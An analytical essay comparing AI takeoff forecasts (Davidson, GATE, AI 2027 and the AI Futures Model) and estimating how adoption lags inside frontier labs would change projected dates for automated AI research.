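Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the effects of AI automation on the whole economy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario of very rapid progress. Its takeoff supplement covers the period in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. The AI Futures Project replaced the supplement's calculations with its AI Futures Model in December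 2025 and has since revised that model.

| Forecast | What turns capability into speed | Allowance for time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of tasks AI could "readily" automate | Up to a year, inside the definition of "readily" |
| GATE, 2025 | Share of tasks automated, set by compute | Extra cost of expanding equipment quickly |
| AI 2027 supplement, 2025 | A multiplier on research speed at each milestone | None of its own |
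| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Share of coding tasks automated, plus skill at choosing research | None of its own |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | The same, fitted to the growth of coding uplift | Whatever lag the observed uplift contains |

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up further growth. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them.

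Two of Davidson's results put a limit on how much adoption could matter. In the best-guess case, closing that gap would take about 12 years if people kept investing in AI but never used it, and about five if they used it for every task as soon as it was able. With slow adoption, the time would fall somewhere in between.

By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if reorganizing the work would be profitable and organizations could do it within a year by making it a priority. This one-year allowance applies both when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks and when it can readily automate 100%, so it has little effect on the time between those points. But the simulation also lets AI speed up research as soon as a task becomes readily automatable, when organizations may not have started reorganizing the work.

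Davidson's simulation omits adoption lags, so Davidson lists this as a limitation and adjusts the final estimates by eye. For research tasks, the simulation gave takeoff times of 1.6, 4.3 and 14.6 years at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which Davidson changed to 1, 5 and 25 years. Lags can explain only the increases in the median and 90th percentile. The lower 10th percentile presumably reflects Davidson's other correction, for the chance of a sudden jump in ability. Because the published numbers combine both corrections, they don't show how long a lag Davidson assumed.

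### GATE

In GATE, training compute and inference compute (the computing power used to run models) together determine which tasks AI can do and how much AI labor is available for each. Adding chips, factories and other equipment quickly costs extra, so their numbers grow gradually in the simulation.

The adjustment costs in GATE delay the purchase of equipment, whereas a company with an adoption lag already has the equipment but isn't fully using it. Raising these costs could imitate slow adoption, but the simulated economy would have too few chips as well as too little automation.

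GATE also leaves out the time workers need to learn. Workers whose tasks are automated either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. A single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize consumption over time, so the model has no managers who set the wrong targets or teams that keep old methods out of habit. An optional extension makes investors unsure how much compute is needed for automation, which can slow investment but not the use of AI that already works.

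### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 supplement divided takeoff into steps between milestones. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI and how many times faster AI would make the research. If people needed four years for a step and AI made research 10 times as fast throughout, the step would take about five months. The forecast assumed that a lab got the corresponding speedup as soon as it reached a milestone. A forecaster who expected staff to use the new AI badly at first could account for this only by choosing a smaller speedup.

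In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. AI and human labor combine to produce code, with diminishing returns, so 100 times as much parallel coding labor counts as only about 10 times as much. Coding labor then combines with compute to produce experiments. The value of those experiments depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting them.

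Once effective compute reaches the level a coding task requires, AI starts doing that task. The December 2025 version still reflected some adoption lags, because the forecasters set the curve to match their estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers.

The new model's central forecast date for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old model's. About two years of the change came from expecting less help from AI before that point. About another two came from slower growth in compute and staff, and from the need for compute to run experiments. The forecasters didn't add any time for people to adapt.

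### From time horizons to coding uplift

The December version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On this basis, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

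*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses of this method. It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much faster horizons will grow as they get longer, and different answers lead to very different dates.

In August 2026 the group therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. It gave the most weight to uplift because, although time horizons are easier to measure, the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon.

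Kokotajlo's simple version takes three numbers. Coding uplift is 2 times now, the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. If U₀ is uplift now and d is the doubling time, uplift after t months is

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the output that AI adds. This gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

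| Assumption changed | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4 times | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 times | 44 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on METR's second developer study. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32 for an Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo expects the true number to be a little lower. The choice of this last number matters least, because by then the gain is growing fast enough to cover the difference in less than four months.

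The doubling time is harder to estimate. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. The surveys also aren't directly comparable, because the first reported a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the second reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose views he respects, think uplift is growing more slowly.

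A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work without programmers. If every agent needed a person to tell it what to build, AI could make engineers 20 times as fast, but the lab would get nothing done without them. The threshold of 20 therefore depends on the assumption that AI will become independent as it becomes more useful.

### Why observed uplift already contains some lag

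In METR's time horizon tests, a model already has the files and permissions it needs. Coding uplift is how much faster employees work with AI, and those employees may have to write instructions, wait for access and check the results. If they report working twice as fast, that figure already includes those delays. A forecaster who extrapolated uplift and then added a separate adoption lag would count some of the delay twice.

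Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, makes a similar point about AI's poor judgment and imperfect alignment. These problems have already reduced uplift, so the trend should reflect them. But if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they could slow the trend later.

The same exception applies to adoption. If staff always get half the gain that AI could give them, observed uplift is lower than the model could provide. But the observed gain (uplift minus 1) doubles as often as the possible gain, so the extrapolation still works.

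Extrapolation can mislead if that share changes. Suppose it rises from half to all of the possible gain over 10 months, while the possible gain doubles every five months. The observed gain then grows eightfold, or doubles about every 3.3 months. Extrapolating that rate from an uplift of 2 would put an Automated Coder 14 months away instead of 21. Once staff had caught up, growth would slow to a doubling every five months. Some of the rapid rise in Anthropic's surveys could come from staff catching up in this way.

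Revenue reflects a different lag, because it depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. The AI Futures Project finds that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods give quite similar dates for an Automated Coder, even though time horizons reflect almost no adoption lag, uplift reflects the lab's lag, and revenue reflects the customers' lag. This could mean that adoption lags make little difference to the date, but the evidence is weak because the forecasters set each method's threshold by judgment and say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

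### Progress as fast as technically feasible

The August update also clarified that the forecast dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and some forecasters had been assuming it while the supporting material implied the opposite.

This condition excludes deliberate delays such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research. The condition is less clear about ordinary slowness, such as a security review that takes a month because the team is short-staffed. A strict reading would exclude this slowness too, because nothing technical prevents the lab from finishing sooner. The forecasts would then leave out much of the adoption lag that comes from management, even though the observed uplift reflects some of it.

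Halstead explicitly allows for unknown delays between an Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives a 25% chance that serial bottlenecks missing from the model, meaning steps that have to happen one after another, make this period last at least six months. This lengthens the period only in simulations where it would otherwise be shorter than six months. For example, a period of two months becomes three months on average.

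Until August, the forecasters' model omitted one such delay, the time needed to train a new AI model before an improvement in training methods can take effect. Adding that time made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead suspects the forecasting model may omit other delays, since real AI research has many more steps. Slow adoption could be one of them, but the six-month minimum is a guess about unknown delays in general, not an estimate of how long staff take to adapt.

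### What lab researchers expected

Expert interviews have also focused on limits other than adoption. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, or 900 times as much intellectual labor. The company in this scenario was already fully automated, so nobody had to learn to use the copies.

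The researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. Most said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Small experiments would gain most, because writing the code takes most of the time, but some methods work only in large models.

Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55, 900 times the labor in the same scenario makes software progress about 42 times as fast if compute for experiments is unchanged. If growth in training compute contributes half of normal progress and doesn't speed up, overall progress is about 22 times as fast. That is slightly above the most optimistic answer in the interviews, so most of these researchers seem to have expected compute to limit progress more than the formula implies.

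One researcher expected large gains from better organization, because executives in human companies can bottleneck information and some teams do work of doubtful value. Another thought resources were already well allocated. The first view suggests that a lab with human managers would get less from the same AI labor than the imaginary company, though the interviews did not quantify the difference.

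Forethought found the five respondents through its professional network and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They answered before coding agents were widely used.

### How the forecasts compare with results

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dated predictions to check against actual progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison for each measure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July it looked more like 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%.

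AI 2027, published in April 2025, places full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. The range of 70 to 90% gives dates between about March and October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, although the forecasters expect growth in compute and staff to slow.

How closely results matched the predictions varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's help with research was much further behind than most other measures.

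Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to a change in their own estimates, although the pattern of capable models and little gain in speed resembles an adoption lag. They had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario, which lowered the starting point.

The outlook from the August grading reversed in November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7x speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

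The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A simpler method, extrapolating the labor uplift reported by staff, gives mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

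This forecast left out adoption lags, which should have made it too fast, but it turned out too slow. Either the lags at Anthropic were short, or the forecasters underestimated something else by enough to outweigh them.

Adoption could still make one of the November methods inaccurate. The method extrapolates the growing research speedup from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If staff are getting better at using the models they have, speedup per point will rise for a while and then level off. The method assumes the rise will continue, and so predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago.

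Greenblatt's reported forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup for 2026 was also too low if METR is right. The speedup is 70% on the AI Futures Project's reading, about two to five times the increase Greenblatt expected. Part of the disagreement is over how much AI was already helping. Kokotajlo's August estimate drew on a private figure from Greenblatt, who thought AI had multiplied research labor by 1.7. Greenblatt's formula converts that to about 1.3 times the pace of software progress, which roughly matches the original forecast.

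Greenblatt describes another forecasting mistake in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks now seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the roughly four times Greenblatt had expected. Horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are shorter than METR's by a factor of only two or three, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

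Naam disagrees on both counts. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data, and Naam finds the gap is widening. The comparisons use different baselines, so both could be partly right. If horizons on real work are as short as Naam says, Anthropic's acceleration is more surprising, because labs would be getting large speedups from models that can reliably finish only fairly short tasks.

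Some writers have not accepted the shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people reacted strongly to METR's report because they had ignored earlier evidence from the labs. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more compute for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, the observed pace is weaker evidence of how well staff are using AI.

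Tadepalli also points out that METR's report covers only AI research. Going from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field may require data from outside the lab, which could take much longer to collect. Davidson, by contrast, takes the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after full automation.

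## How long adoption lags could last in a frontier lab

The forecasters had no measured adoption lag to put into their models, but it is easy to work out how much a lag of a given length would matter. The potential gain from AI (uplift minus 1) is what staff would get if they used the current models as well as possible. Suppose it doubles every D months, and the gain staff actually get equals the potential gain of L months earlier. They then realize this share of the potential:

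share realized = 2^(−L/D)

| Lag | Share realized, doubling every 5 months | Share realized, doubling every 3.5 months | Potential uplift if staff now get 2 times (5-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% | 82% | 2.1 times |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 44% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 19% | 9% | 6.3 times |

Kokotajlo's median doubling time for the gain in coding is five months, and the adjusted trend in Anthropic's staff surveys gives 3.5 months. The faster models improve, the more of the potential gain is lost to the same adoption lag.

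With a constant lag of L months, the realized gain still doubles every five months but reaches each level L months late. If the lag grows by k months every month, growth slows, and the doubling time rises from D to D/(1 − k) months. With D at 5, a lag that lengthens by one month every four months raises the doubling time to 6.7 months, and one that shrinks at the same rate cuts it to four.

Adoption lags could get longer or shorter over time. Security reviews may take longer as models become more dangerous, and it takes longer to find out whether an agent can handle a month-long project than an hour-long one. But agents may also take over more of the work of integrating themselves into the lab's workflows.

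In practice, staff get part of the gain immediately and the rest later. If the gain from each improvement arrives evenly over four months, the effect is the same as a fixed lag of about 1.9 months.

### How the delays add up

No lab has published how long each kind of delay lasts, so the ranges below are rough estimates from scattered evidence. A lab's first move from chatbots to agents takes much longer than switching from one model to the next.

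| Delay | First move to agents | Each later model | Order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and tooling | 1 to 5 months | Up to 6 weeks | Mostly first | Moderate for software, weak for research |
| Learning | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 6 weeks | Parallel, after access | Moderate |
| Trust | 2 to 6 months | 2 to 8 weeks | Parallel, after access | Weak |
| Team redesign | 3 to 12 months | Up to 3 months | Parallel, after access | Weak |
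| Repair of technical debt | 1 to 6 months | Up to 6 weeks | Parallel, after access | Weak |
| Training a model that uses the new findings | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months | Last | Weak |

The range for learning is based mainly on reports from Anthropic's staff, who described large gains within six weeks of getting Mythos Preview. The range for tooling is based on the five months that OpenAI's team spent building with Codex. Much of that tooling would carry over to the next model.

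The range for trust comes from the earlier calculation of checking time. At five similar tasks a day, a researcher needs just over a week to check 30 results and 12 weeks to check 300. Almost all the evidence on team redesign comes from other kinds of companies. Technical debt fits the table least well because it reverses part of a gain the team has already made.

For each later model, access comes first and the other adoption delays overlap, so the total delay is between two weeks and a little over four months. With a five-month doubling time, the lab would realize 94% of the potential gain at the shortest delay and 55% at the longest. If the delays ran one after another, the longest total would be about nine months. The first move to agents would take 4 to 17 months. Anthropic's code output kept climbing for more than a year after the preview of Claude Code, which is compatible with that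 range, but better models explain part of the climb.

The last row of the table is not an adoption lag, because practice doesn't shorten a training run. A finding about fine-tuning can reach users sooner than one about pretraining. If we add three to six months to the range for later models, a model's benchmark scores may reflect how well staff were using AI models from 3.5 to 10.5 months earlier.

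A lag of a full year for every model looks implausible. If Anthropic's staff had a coding uplift of 4 in April and were 12 months behind what AI made possible, Mythos Preview could have made them about 17 times as fast. That is close to the 20 times that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder, yet in October METR found that AI still couldn't make major contributions on its own to the core of model training. The argument is weaker if the true uplift was only 2, because the potential uplift would then have been 6.3.

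### Whether AI can do its own integration

How far these ranges could shrink depends largely on how much of the integration work AI can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that integration is close to trivial, because models are general and in some ways resemble people. A hospital that bought an older tool for predicting sepsis needed a decision by its medical director, a large contract, IT specialists and training sessions. By contrast, doctors who started asking ChatGPT about their cases mostly bypassed the institution.

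The same essay argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that worries about slow adoption mostly don't apply inside AI labs. Labs face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using AI, and nothing stops them from using the latest models, though Anthropic's 14-day wait is now a small exception. But letting agents submit work to a training cluster changes a lab's work much more than asking AI for a second opinion changes a doctor's, so the ease with which doctors do this is weak evidence that labs will adopt agents as easily.

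Ryan Greenblatt made a more specific proposal in January 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. A company could train a model on its own codebase and infrastructure, so that staff would only have to explain the project at hand. Greenblatt estimated that to do a week's worth of human work, an AI would write fewer than 20,000 lines, at about 10 tokens each, and read not much more than that. The total is around 400,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window. The company could also keep training the model on feedback from its staff, though confidentiality might put some of that data off limits.

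The post's author, a programmer with 35 years of experience, doubted that delegation would scale so well. Managing capable junior developers had sometimes taken more work than doing the job alone, because they didn't understand the situation well enough and it was hard to explain. As sole technical lead, the author had never run a team that produced more than about five times what the author could alone. Senior people who delegate all the detailed work may also lose the experience their judgment depends on.

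Greenblatt replied that people would put up with more hassle for assistants who worked around the clock at 10 times human speed. A company also has to train an AI only once before copying it, whereas it has to train every new employee. This seems right for knowledge that all projects share, such as how to use the cluster. Training once helps less with the reasons for last week's change of plan, which someone has to explain to every copy that needs them.

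Greenblatt also estimated about a 20% chance that AI would be multiplying research labor at an AI company tenfold by January 2027, or 25% with some allowance for human adoption time. If the chance of sufficiently capable AI had risen steadily from zero over the two years before January 2027, the five-point difference would correspond to a lag of just under five months. The implied lag is shorter because most of the probability presumably fell late in that period.

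Two trends favor short lags even if AI does only part of the integration. Newer models need fewer workarounds than older ones did, and labs are competing to improve their models first. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people dismiss the reasons for slow deployment with remarks about "competitive pressures". The objection is mainly about courts, regulation and old systems across the economy, which the essay separates from models improving themselves. Inside a lab, competition can also lengthen lags, since a team racing to finish a model may put off the tooling and reorganization that would speed up the next one.

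### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for long lags. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a guide to their 2025 essay of the same name, they describe four stages: developing a capability, turning it into a product, individuals learning to use it, and organizations and laws changing around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better models don't remove the limits on the last two.

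Narayanan and Kapoor stress that having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan writes that "adoption happens at human speed" and notes that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both findings describe the general public, and the second dates from 2024.

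Use of thinking models also rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them, so a lag can close quickly when nobody has to learn anything. A lab can do the same for its staff by changing a default setting. But a default setting can't settle who approves an agent's experiments or who is responsible when one goes wrong, so the argument about human speed applies best to trust and team redesign.

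History also gives some reason for optimism about those delays in particular. An article published by the IMF (2025) argues that computing raised productivity faster than steam had, and that society has become better at using new technologies. Anthropic's account of its own work suggests an even faster pace, with a chatbot period in 2023–2025 and a coding-agent period in 2025–2026. A team that took 12 months to reorganize around coding agents would have finished at about the time the next way of working arrived.

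Tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, is another reason to expect long lags. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, so a model can't learn it by reading. In the discussion with Greenblatt, a commenter called Thane gave an example from AI research. One improvement may need a model's internal data in a certain format, while another is faster because it always keeps that data in a different one. Someone has to know about both to see the conflict, and a large training system contains a great many such dependencies.

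*Lab vs. Life* also considers the counterarguments that AI may adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced companies to change jobs to suit them, and that skills such as coding may be learnable without years of feedback from the outside world. Labs have a further advantage because much of their tacit knowledge leaves traces in code, experiment logs and chat threads. Agents can search those traces for conflicts like the one in Thane's example, and they can test combinations that no document describes. But testing large training runs is expensive, and an experienced person may still be needed to anticipate conflicts that appear only at full scale.

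Narayanan and Kapoor point to citation studies, which have found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If agents multiply the number of experiments, a lab's leaders may fall back on familiar ideas because they can't assess the new ones. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but sees no reason to think it is specific to AI research. More practice with agents would not necessarily fix the problem, so it resembles a bottleneck more than a lag.

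The two sides are closer on labs than their titles suggest. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed a future in which companies use AI mainly to build better AI, so outsiders notice little until late. Narayanan predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra asked what Narayanan would make of records showing AI systems quickly gaining authority inside a lab, leading teams and handling procurement and large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change many of the views they had discussed.

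Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which is a step toward AI controlling a budget but not the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They don't expect this to produce superintelligence, because they think the obstacles outside the technology would remain.

The evidence favors a lag of weeks to a few months for each new model at a frontier lab. The human-speed argument is a good reason to expect lags in the upper half of that range for work that requires several teams to agree, but it is a much better argument for long lags among the lab's customers.

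### The gain still in store

If models stopped improving, the realized gain at a lab with a fixed lag of L months would grow at its old rate for L more months and then stop. The last column of the first table shows the final gain. A lab with an uplift of 2 would reach 2.5 with a three-month lag, or 6.3 with a one-year lag.

The effect on total output would be smaller. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else sped up, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.33 for a coding uplift of 2 and 1.43 for an uplift of 2.5. Closing a three-month lag in coding would therefore raise total output by only about 7%, while closing a year's lag would raise it by 30%.

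People disagree about how much untapped potential current models have elsewhere. Anthropic expects major changes from today's models even without further progress. In a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the claim that existing systems would transform the economy if progress stopped. Patel thinks large companies make little use of AI because missing capabilities make it hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. If Patel is right, the models have less untapped potential than they seem to, and there is less of a lag to close. Mowshowitz's own experience suggests that the last step can be short, because once a model is good enough for a task and Mowshowitz has worked out how to use it, the job is done. A halt in model progress would settle part of this disagreement by showing how long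 speedup kept rising on unchanged models.

### Measuring a pause or a new model

Gains still to come from adopting existing models make a pause in model development look less effective than it is. Suppose a lab with a three-month adoption lag and an uplift of 2 stops improving its models for six months, then resumes where it left off.

| Months since the pause began | Uplift without a pause | Uplift with a six-month pause |
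|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

The pause has no visible effect for the first three months. An observer who compared uplift before the pause with uplift at its end would find an increase and might conclude that the pause had failed. The full effect appears only in month nine, three months after the pause ends. From then on, the lab is six months behind where it would have been, however long its lag is.

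This example assumes that all progress stops, whereas other research continues during Anthropic's six-week postponement. Benchmark scores would respond even later than uplift. Anyone judging a pause needs to estimate what would have happened without it and keep measuring after it ends.

A new model poses the opposite problem, because early measurements miss later gains. If its benefits arrive evenly over four months, staff have only about 6% of them after a week. Hua's study of model upgrades, which looked only one week past each release, would have missed nearly all of such a gain. A longer comparison would overlap with the next release. If models arrive every two months and take four to absorb, staff are always learning to use two at once, and an increase after the second release may be partly due to the first.

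A lab could separate the effect of a new model from that of practice and better tooling by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its researchers and making the rest wait eight weeks. Any productivity gain among those still using the old model would come from practice and tooling. The difference between the groups would show what the new model adds, and if that difference kept widening, staff were still learning to use the model. The groups would have to limit how much code and how many results they shared, or the group with the old model would benefit from the new one. Anthropic's 14-day wait creates a shorter version of this comparison whenever safety researchers get a new model before capabilities researchers do, but the two groups do different work and two weeks may be too short to see much.
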